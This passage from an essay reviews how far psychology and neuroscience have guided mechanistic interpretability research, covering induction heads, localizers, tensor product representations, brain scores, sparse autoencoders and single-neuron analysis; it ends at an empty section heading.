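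An induction head depends on the output of an earlier head, and they can work together in two ways. In K-composition, the earlier head labels each token with the one before it, so the first "table" carries the label "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that label, "table", and copies it. In Q-composition, the earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and passes on its position, 2. The induction head then copies the token at position 3.

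Psychologists study episodic memory, the memory of particular events, by asking people to learn a list of words and recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains both tendencies with a mental context that changes gradually as people study the list:

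new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

Here β determines how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its size constant. In a simple version with β at 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, and the context after three words contains 0.7 of the third word, 0.5 of the second and 0.36 of the first. CMR links each word to the context just before it. Recalling a word brings back its old context, which brings neighbouring words to mind because their contexts were similar. The neighbours that came after the recalled word have an advantage because a word becomes part of the context only after people have studied it.

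*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that CMR has the same structure as Q-composition. One of CMR's memory stores takes a word and returns the context in which it occurred, much as the earlier head returns a position. Another store takes that context and returns the word linked to it, much as the induction head does.

They then gave trained models repeated lists of random tokens and measured where each head attended. Induction heads attended to the correct token and also to its neighbours, with more attention to later neighbours than earlier ones. CMR described this pattern much better than a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Across 12 models, CMR's average error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for the bell curve. The best-fitting values of β were also in a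 similar range to those for people.

However, this fit describes which tokens a head attends to, not how it finds them. A K-composition head can attend to the same tokens as a Q-composition head, so the fit is not evidence for Q-composition. CMR also fitted some heads that are not induction heads, including one that attends to earlier copies of the current token. CMR must update its context one word at a time, while a language model receives the positions of all the tokens at once. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

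The ablation experiment by Ji-An and colleagues has a similar limitation. They switched off the 10 per cent of heads that fitted CMR best, and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, the improvement was smaller than when they switched off random heads. But they acknowledge that some other property of the heads might be responsible. A more informative control would be to switch off strong induction heads that fit CMR badly.

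In this case psychology mainly supplied a new description of attention heads that researchers already knew about. It also suggested that a head's attention should spread to neighbouring tokens and favour later ones, which the researchers could test by measuring the models directly. Those measurements would be valid even if every experiment on free recall were flawed.

### Units that respond to sentences

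Neuroscientists locate the human language network with a test called a localizer. They scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and select the brain areas that respond more to the sentences. People with damage confined to these areas have severe difficulty with language but can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others think.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They ranked each model's units by how much more active they were for sentences than for made-up words. In ten of the models, they ablated some of the top-ranked units and, for comparison, the same number of units chosen at random from the rest.

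Removing the selected 0.125 per cent of units substantially reduced scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.8 for the selected units and 0.1 for random ones. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the units and prompted the models with "The quick brown fox", models that had lost the selected units produced gibberish, while models that had lost random units mostly continued with "jumps over the lazy dog".

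The selected units responded less to computer code and equations than to sentences, although language models see plenty of both in training. This suggests that the units don't simply respond more to sentences than to made-up words because sentences are more familiar. Like the human language network, they responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled sentences or to grammatical sentences with made-up words, and least to scrambled made-up words. Small sets of these units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets did.

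The method and the hypothesis therefore came from neuroscience, but the ablations tested the hypothesis without relying on evidence from the brain. Unlike people with damaged language areas, who can still reason, a model without its language units could not do any task presented in words. This is unsurprising, since text is the only input these models have.

The same approach was much less successful for other abilities. Neuroscientists locate the brain's theory of mind network, which people use to reason about what others think, by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They locate the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult problems of many kinds, by comparing responses to hard and easy tasks such as sums. Using the same comparisons, AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for social reasoning in only four of ten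 models and for difficult reasoning in three.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, added a control to this experiment by also ablating the units that the localizer ranked lowest. Across 11 language models and five models that also process images, ablating the top-ranked units did not do significantly more harm than the controls. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than ablating the top-ranked ones. The units selected with sums mattered more for tests of social reasoning than the units selected with stories about beliefs. A researcher who assumed that the localizer finds the same thing in a model as in a brain would have mislabelled both sets of units.

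The comparison with the brain's language network depends on how researchers define a network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits that five models use for ten tasks. Circuits for grammatical tasks had little in common with circuits for reasoning and factual recall, but they also had little in common with one another, whereas in the human brain grammatical tasks share a network. Still, the grammatical circuits did better on one another's tasks than on reasoning and factual recall, so they may share some mechanisms.

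The best evidence for a human-like division of labour comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, not by how active they were. For each of 46 tasks they wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated

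importance = (activity on one question − activity on the other) × (sensitivity of the answer to the neuron)

The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain. Across six models, the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 per cent if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent if they were not. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the altered question, and tested the models on the other tasks:

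| Neurons replaced | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could produce some of this overlap. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, without the neuroscience labels, they largely recovered the four domains.

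These results support the hypothesis drawn from neuroscience. However, Han and colleagues note that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what is generally known. The models match neuroscientists' expectations about the brain, but the brain itself might divide some of the tasks differently.

### Symbols inside vectors

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain thought unless they contained symbols. They pointed out that thinking is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The natural explanation is that both thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. If a network's representations had no such parts, it could be capable of one thought but not the other, and nothing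 would explain why people are always capable of both. If the representations did have such parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, the network would merely implement a symbolic system.

A network represents things with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but adding the vectors does not preserve how those things are arranged. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 3).

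In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, tensor product representations. Each part of a structure is a filler, such as "cats", and has a role, such as subject. Roles have vectors too, for example (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. To combine a filler with its role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid. One then adds the grids together. With these simple roles, each filler ends up in its own column:

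| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

If the roles have less convenient vectors, the numbers from different fillers mix, and no column belongs to a single word. A linear calculation can still recover each filler exactly, as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part can be recoverable from a vector without existing there as something that affects what the system does.

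McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone designing them to. Smolensky is one of the researchers. They write a network's vector for a whole structure as

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f is a filler, r its role and ⊗ the multiplication just described, while W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. They find the values that best approximate the network's own vectors, then put the approximations into the network in place of the originals. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what it needs.

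Researchers trained networks with four different architectures to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When a formula defined each letter's role as its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks gave entirely correct answers from the resulting approximations at least 97 per cent of the time on average, in every combination of architecture and task. A formula that ignored order succeeded only when the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order makes no difference. A formula based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the one based on position, although it had 729 roles instead of 21.

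The formula also worked for language models. In seven of them, McCoy and colleagues used it to approximate the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, from which a separately trained network could often reconstruct the sentence. In one model, GPT-OSS, they used tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and the model's behaviour changed little when they replaced the representations of the varying part of the input with the formula's approximations. They also edited a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This edit is a good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one filler's role changed the behaviour accordingly.

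Cognitive science made its most useful contribution here by supplying a precise hypothesis that could easily have failed. The evidence came from experiments on networks. For sentences of varying structure, roles based on word order gave a much better approximation than roles based on a word's place in the grammatical structure, which a linguist might have expected to fit better.

Psychologists have found that people also encode the positions of letters from both ends when they spell. Counting from both ends includes all the information in counting from either end, so it will always do at least as well. The similarity between people and the networks is therefore not a reason to think that they share a method. McCoy and colleagues point out that their method can show that a formula is sufficient without showing that the network uses every part of it. They do not claim to explain how the networks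 compute these vectors.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two pathways at the same time, without carrying. One estimates the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit from a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a sum that must end in 5.

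The estimate and the last digit are together enough to determine the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The model never has to carry a 1, because the estimate already reflects the size of the whole sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the carrying method. It had presumably learned this explanation from human-written text, while its ability to add came from training to produce correct answers. A researcher who treated human arithmetic or the model's description as evidence about the mechanism would have become more confident in the wrong account. Treating carrying as a hypothesis would have been less misleading, because tracing the computation would have ruled it out.

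Psychologists distinguish people's exact calculation from their rough sense of quantity, and someone who started from that distinction might have guessed that the model has separate pathways. But psychology contains many accounts of arithmetic, so a resemblance that researchers notice only after studying the model is weak evidence.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

In the most common comparison between language models and people, researchers give a model the same sentences that people read in a scanner, then use linear regression to predict the people's brain activity from the model's internal activity. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity, usually divided by the highest value that the noise in the recordings allows, is called a brain score. This comparison does not concern any particular circuit. Language models score well, which has led some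 researchers to suggest that the models process language as people do.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, investigated where such scores come from. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together look alike whatever the person is reading. In earlier studies, researchers had chosen the test sentences at random, so many came from the same passages as the sentences used to fit the regression. Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature encoding only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did and accounted for most of the variation that the models explained.

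They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. An untrained model now explained nothing in the brain data beyond what sentence length and position in the passage explained. For a trained model, those two features and a set of fixed word vectors accounted for most of the score. A fixed vector represents a word the same way in every sentence, although the researchers gave each pronoun the vector of the word it referred to. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little. A high brain score on these data is therefore mostly evidence for the already accepted claim that the model represents what words mean.

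Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the correspondence against other objections. The study compared 19 language models with scans of six people reading 243 sentences. Each scan had about 200,000 measurements, so many that a high correlation might arise by chance. The main results remained after Parra reduced the measurements to 50 dimensions. The best model scored 0.65 after its correlation was divided by a noise limit of 0.32, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.2.

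Parra also tested three models with a similar design and training objective that had learned from proteins instead of text, and the correspondence with the brain disappeared. This is good evidence that being a large network of this type isn't enough to score well. It doesn't answer Feghhi and colleagues' objection, because a model trained on proteins wouldn't be expected to represent the meanings of English words. Parra also found that removing information about word order from language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. This suggests that something beyond the meanings of individual words contributes to the scores, but removing this information from a model trained to rely on it may disrupt everything the model does.

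Neuroscience provides very general evidence in this comparison. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in a review of the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*. They interpret successful prediction as a sign that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism. As with image networks, a high prediction score gives no reason to prefer one account of a circuit over another.

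*From Prediction to Understanding* uses the language model Centaur as an example of how a model can predict people's choices without working as people do. Researchers trained Centaur further on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, which made its internal activity correspond better to human brain scans. Yet critics found that it could sometimes predict choices accurately without any information about the task. It did so by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, a method that people doing the task cannot be using.

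### What human text can explain

A resemblance between a language model and people may come from the human text that the model learned from, and not from a shared mechanism. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of a shared mechanism is 0.3, and that a shared mechanism always produces a match. If learning from human text would produce the same match 80 per cent of the time anyway, observing it raises the chance of a shared mechanism only to 0.35:

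0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.35

If the network had learned from something unrelated to people, and the chance of a match without a shared mechanism were only 10 per cent, the same observation would raise the probability of a shared mechanism to 81 per cent.

All five comparisons involve models trained on human text, but the problem affects them differently. It is especially clear for brain scores, where Parra's protein models show that the correspondence depends on having learned from human language, as we would expect if the text produced it. The resemblance between induction heads and human memory may have a similar explanation. Writers return to their topics, so when a word occurs again, the words that surrounded it earlier are likely to occur again too. A head that spreads its attention to those neighbours would help predict such text whether or not human memory works in that way. Testing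 the heads on random tokens does not remove this possibility, because the heads had already formed during training.

The division between kinds of reasoning could also come partly from the text, since people write about feelings, physical objects and computer code in different places and in different words. GPT-2 also learned from human text but did not separate the three kinds, so exposure to text is not enough by itself, though the six larger models learned from far more of it. In the arithmetic case, human text seems to explain how the model described its method, but the model used a different method.

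McCoy and colleagues' letter-list networks largely avoid the problem, because they learned from randomly generated lists that reflect nothing about human thought. Similar representations still appeared, so tasks that depend on order may favour such representations in general. Researchers could test the other comparisons by training models on data that people did not produce and checking whether the resemblance remains.

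Linguists have also compared models with people using impossible languages, which are artificial languages whose rules no human language follows. Suzuki and Sugawara report critics' argument that children struggle with these languages while language models learn them as easily as real ones. If so, models and children must learn differently, even if their English becomes similar. But *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages less well than English.

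### Categories chosen in advance

Researchers who look for categories from psychology in a language model are likely to find them, even if the model relies on different ones. People have written a great deal about the distinctions that psychologists study, so a model trained on human text probably represents most of them in some form.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied how eight models represent the jealousy people feel when somebody else does better than they do. From four factors that affect this feeling according to psychological research, they chose superiority (whether the other person did better) and relevance (whether the activity matters to one's sense of self). They left out two factors they considered secondary, which were how similar the two people are and whether the jealous person has other successes to fall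 back on.

For each factor, they collected pairs of short stories that differed only in that factor, and took the average difference in the model's activity as the factor's direction. They kept only the pairs that the model itself judged as the researchers did. They found a direction for jealousy in the same way, then tested how well the other directions predicted it in new stories:

jealousy ≈ β₀ + β₁ × superiority + β₂ × relevance + β₃ × weekday

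The day of the week served as a control, because it should not affect jealousy. Superiority and relevance predicted jealousy well, while the weekday had almost no weight. Steering activity along the direction for either factor also changed the models' jealousy ratings as expected. Shou and Guan conclude that the models represent jealousy broadly as people do, as a combination of the two factors in which superiority triggers jealousy and relevance amplifies it.

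The steering results are evidence that both directions affect the models' judgements. They do not show that a model builds jealousy from these two parts, because the equation included no other plausible part. The weekday control rules out an irrelevant factor, but a better alternative to test would be something like unfairness, or how unpleasant the story is. Keeping only the stories on which the model agreed with the researchers also removed the cases most likely to show that its categories differ from theirs.

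The equation does not fit the psychological theory very well either. If relevance amplifies superiority, it should matter only when somebody else has done better, and the researchers' own labels follow this rule. On their scale from 1 to 5, a story scores 5 if both factors are present, 2 if only superiority is present and 1 otherwise. The equation instead adds the factors, so relevance has the same effect in every story. Such a sum can still account for 79 per cent of the variation in the labels if the four types of story are equally common. A good fit therefore does not show whether relevance amplifies superiority or simply adds to it. Including the product of the two factors in the equation would have tested this directly.

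Shou and Guan plausibly suggest that the models acquired this structure from large amounts of human text. If so, the match may show only that the models have learned how people write about jealousy. Researchers can reduce the risk by deriving the categories from the data, as Han and colleagues did when they grouped tasks by shared neurons without using the labels. But all 46 tasks came from four domains that neuroscientists had already distinguished, so the grouping could not have revealed a division of labour in the models that has no counterpart in human psychology.

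## Has neuroscience been a good guide to methods and to the unit of analysis?

A finding about brains can support an explanation of a network only if the finding is right, which depends on the methods neuroscientists used to reach it. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of those methods, so a flawed method could mislead both fields. Researchers can check a method by using it on a machine that people already understand.

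### Treating a microprocessor as a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. A simulation based on this map can run old video games and record the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

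In their lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected some games but not others, and some stopped only one. A neuroscientist who found brain cells like these last ones might conclude that they are responsible for that one behaviour. By the same reasoning, some of the chip's transistors would be responsible for Donkey Kong.

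A transistor needed to start Donkey Kong but not the other two games is not necessarily specific to Donkey Kong. The chip reads a game's instructions from memory and carries them out with general-purpose circuits, such as circuits that add two binary digits. If only Donkey Kong, of the three games, requires a particular operation to start, disabling a transistor that performs it may stop only that game, but a fourth game might need the same transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because any failure would then have concerned that operation.

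Their other analyses also found patterns that were real but uninformative, and a few that were false:

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting parts by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples have no direct connection with that brightness |
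| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those in brains | They are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (a small store for results) does not affect the other stores | It does |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some follow the chip's clock, and another the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

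Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain. They also simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, so the chip did only a small part of what it can do. Artificial networks also differ from processors. A processor keeps its program in memory, so no transistor could have been specific to one game, whereas a network's weights contain everything it learned in training. Ablation can therefore find specialised units in a network, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did when they removed language units. The microprocessor study shows only that a selective effect of ablation does not by itself establish a specialised function.

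That still weakens the case for using brains as evidence. If a tuning curve can mislead researchers about a transistor, it can also mislead them about a neuron, which makes reports that brains have some feature less reliable. When a feature is rare, even a low false-positive rate greatly reduces the value of a match, as the earlier calculation showed, and nobody knows the rate for most neuroscience methods.

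### Trying the tools on networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the field's methods on trained networks. These resemble brains more than a processor does because they have many simple units with learned connections. They don't have to work as brains do for this test, since even two animals may perform a task in different ways, and a good method should reveal how each does it.

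Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, whereas the engineers of the 6502 chip knew how it worked. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may read it into their results. Without a known answer, they have to judge a method by whether it suggests a further experiment that comes out as predicted. Lindsay grades results, from worst to best, by whether they are uninterpretable, offer some intuition, guide a new experiment, or are confirmed by such an experiment.

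Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite noise in the images. An analysis might separate the network's activity into components that depend on the digit and components that depend on the noise. Researchers should then remove the noise components and check that the network recognises digits better. If the analysis cannot separate the components, the result is inconclusive. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, since failed analyses usually go unpublished.

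The standard isn't foolproof, because an intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason, as happened in the interpretability illusions. But it would show how often each method succeeds, which neuroscientists don't know. Some results already suggest caution. Lindsay describes a 2019 study of recurrent networks in which comparisons of representational geometry partly reflected properties unrelated to what the networks computed. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks represent easy features more strongly than hard ones, so analyses of their activity may miss hard features that matter just as much. It also questions treating how well one animal predicts another as the upper limit for a model. Two animals might represent an important part of the same computation in incompatible ways, and the comparison would then treat that part as noise. This is a problem for Cao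 and Yamins's proposal to judge networks by how well one animal matches another.

Neuroscientists have also discovered mistakes that interpretability researchers can avoid. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The team had used a common analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. With 50,000 measurement points, for example, a test with a one-in-a-thousand false alarm rate will produce about 50 false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar artefacts in artificial neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has not learned anything to explain. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical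 estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives.

*Trading places*, a 2026 essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes how neuroscience and machine learning have exchanged goals. Neuroscientists increasingly try to predict brain activity, while machine-learning researchers look for causal explanations. The essay illustrates the difference with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's disease but can cause headaches. Headaches might help to predict that a patient will improve, but treating them would not undo the improvement. A causal explanation has to keep making correct predictions after such interventions. The essay argues that stimulating and silencing the parts of a complex system and measuring their tuning may not be enough to explain it. It cites evidence from artificial networks, where circuits are difficult to find and some interventions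 give misleading results, as a reason for neuroscientists to doubt the same methods in brains.

### What interpretability inherited

Kuhn also argued that sciences normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of thought through networks of simple units. He is responding to the common claim that the field does not have a paradigm yet.

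According to Sharkey, the inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that later stages build abstract representations from simpler ones. The methods also resemble those of neuroscience. Collecting the images that most excite a unit is essentially what Hubel and Wiesel did with cats, and ablation follows the same principle as burning or cooling part of a brain. Both fields also reward similar discoveries. Neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported a unit that responds to Donald Trump.

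A commenter with a background in neuroscience objected that many of these ideas do not clearly belong to neuroscience, because they date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when researchers on brains, minds and AI often worked together. The commenter added that scientists in almost every field remove or increase something to see what happens. Interpretability researchers would surely have thought of ablation even if computational neuroscience had never existed, though they might have used some other methods less. Another commenter complained that Sharkey's history left out the rest of the research on explaining machine-learning models, where many of the same problems had already come up.

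Sharkey accepts that the choice of history is subjective, and doubts that closer study of neuroscience would have saved the field much time. But the shared background matters for judging evidence, whoever had the ideas first. If two fields look for representations with the same methods, both may report them partly because the methods are designed to find them, which makes their agreement less independent than it seems.

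The inheritance also includes habits that began as practical necessities. Neuroscientists mostly study activity, and Sharkey suspects that this is partly because the strengths of biological synapses are so hard to measure. In a network, the equivalent strengths are simply numbers in a file. Sharkey and others are therefore developing parameter decomposition, which divides the weights themselves into parts:

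weights = component₁ + component₂ + component₃ + …

Each component should perform one role, and researchers should be able to remove the components that the network does not need for a particular input. When Sharkey wrote, the method was not yet reliable or practical for large networks.

### One neuron or many?

Interpretability researchers have drawn on neuroscience in choosing whether to study single neurons or populations. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that a fairly small number of highly selective neurons could account for what an animal perceives. On this view, researchers should find out what each neuron detects. Later neuroscientists put more emphasis on information that many cells carry together.

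Part of the reason was mixed selectivity, in which one neuron responds to a combination of variables. Suppose an animal has to respond when exactly one of two conditions, *a* and *b*, holds. If each is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, the correct response is

a + b − 2ab

One cell that responds to *a* and another that responds to *b* can supply the first two terms, but no weighted sum of their activity gives the third. A cell that adds *a* and *b* does not help either. A cell that responds only when both conditions hold has nonlinear mixed selectivity. It supplies *ab*, and a later cell can then compute the answer with a weighted sum. A population with many such mixtures makes many different responses easy to compute, even though its individual cells may be hard to describe.

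In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues found such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in complex tasks. They could still decode a variable from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it, a result that Hu and colleagues cite in particular. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed the information carried by the others.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how common such cells are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in part of the prefrontal cortex, and less in part of the parietal cortex. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* presents mixed selectivity as a way to reconcile the older view with newer evidence, and stresses that how individual neurons encode information still matters. So the claim that populations matter more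 than individual neurons is less settled than it may appear from outside the field.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance in artificial networks. Lindsay cites this and later studies as evidence that strong selectivity can even accompany worse performance. Lindsay also suggests that neuroscientists may have valued selectivity so highly because for a long time they could record from only one neuron at a time.

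### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers also kept finding polysemantic units, which respond to apparently unrelated things. One famous unit in an image network responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, and neuroscience had a method for separating features that share units. Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on natural images is an early example of sparse coding, which describes each input with a few active elements from a large set. The sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's internal activity. It is a second network that learns a list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds the first network's activity from them:

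activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

In a common version, training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

where the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on cannot be negative. The second term makes it costly to use many directions at once, and λ determines how costly. There can be many more directions than units, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature.

The penalty can also make the method misleading. Suppose a network has two units, and the first represents "red" and the second represents "car". A red car produces activity of (1, 1). The autoencoder can describe this as 1 of red plus 1 of car, for a total of 2. It could also learn a separate "red car" direction, (0.71, 0.71), and use about 1.41 of it. If red cars are common in the training data, the penalty favours the extra direction because the total is lower, even though the network represents the two properties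 separately.

Sharkey notes that a small dictionary of directions can omit features, that a larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones, and that researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey takes these problems as a sign that sparsity may be the wrong thing to aim for. Neuroscience supplied a useful method, but it relies on the assumption that a sparse description is the right one, and its success on natural images could not show that this assumption holds inside a language model.

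### The return of the single unit

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual units too soon. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with improvements engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Hardly any units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Units in the smaller ones responded to broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than to unrelated things.

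Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one job. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

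A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short written descriptions could predict what units do. Given only a unit's description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers ablated a unit and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. They accept that some units have several unrelated roles.

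*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates units and what they contribute to a model's output. One unit in a Llama model is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of a Gospel. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

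This example suggests that a method inherited from neuroscience made units look less coherent than they are. Neuroscientists usually describe a cell by what activates it, because they can rarely trace all its effects on the cells that follow. Interpretability researchers adopted the same approach, even though a network's weights show exactly what each unit passes on.

The population view still has some support. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, though most of those units represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that single units could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

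There is also disagreement about how few units a model needs at a time. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of unit activations in the parts of a model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 models needed when their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more units. An explanation involving 286,000 units would be hard to understand even if each unit were easy to describe. This study did not test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

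### What the population lesson would have ruled out

If interpretability researchers had required explanations to be about populations of units, they would have rejected explanations based on single units, including the account of curve detector 3b:379, however well those explanations did in tests. They would also have had little reason to retrain InceptionV1 and look at its last layer again. Requiring explanations to fit Barlow's view would have been no better, because it would have discouraged researchers from looking for facts spread across many units.

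Sharkey thought that the field lost time by not taking mixed selectivity into account earlier. If Cammarata is right, taking it more seriously might have led researchers to abandon units they could have understood even sooner than they did. A researcher could have cited neuroscience for either position. The lesson from mixed selectivity was useful as a source of hypotheses, since it encouraged people to try sparse autoencoders, but it was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Both sides of the 2026 debate relied on experiments with networks. Neuroscience is also not to blame for the whole detour, since researchers had found the puzzling units in the networks themselves.

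### Borrowing rules of inference

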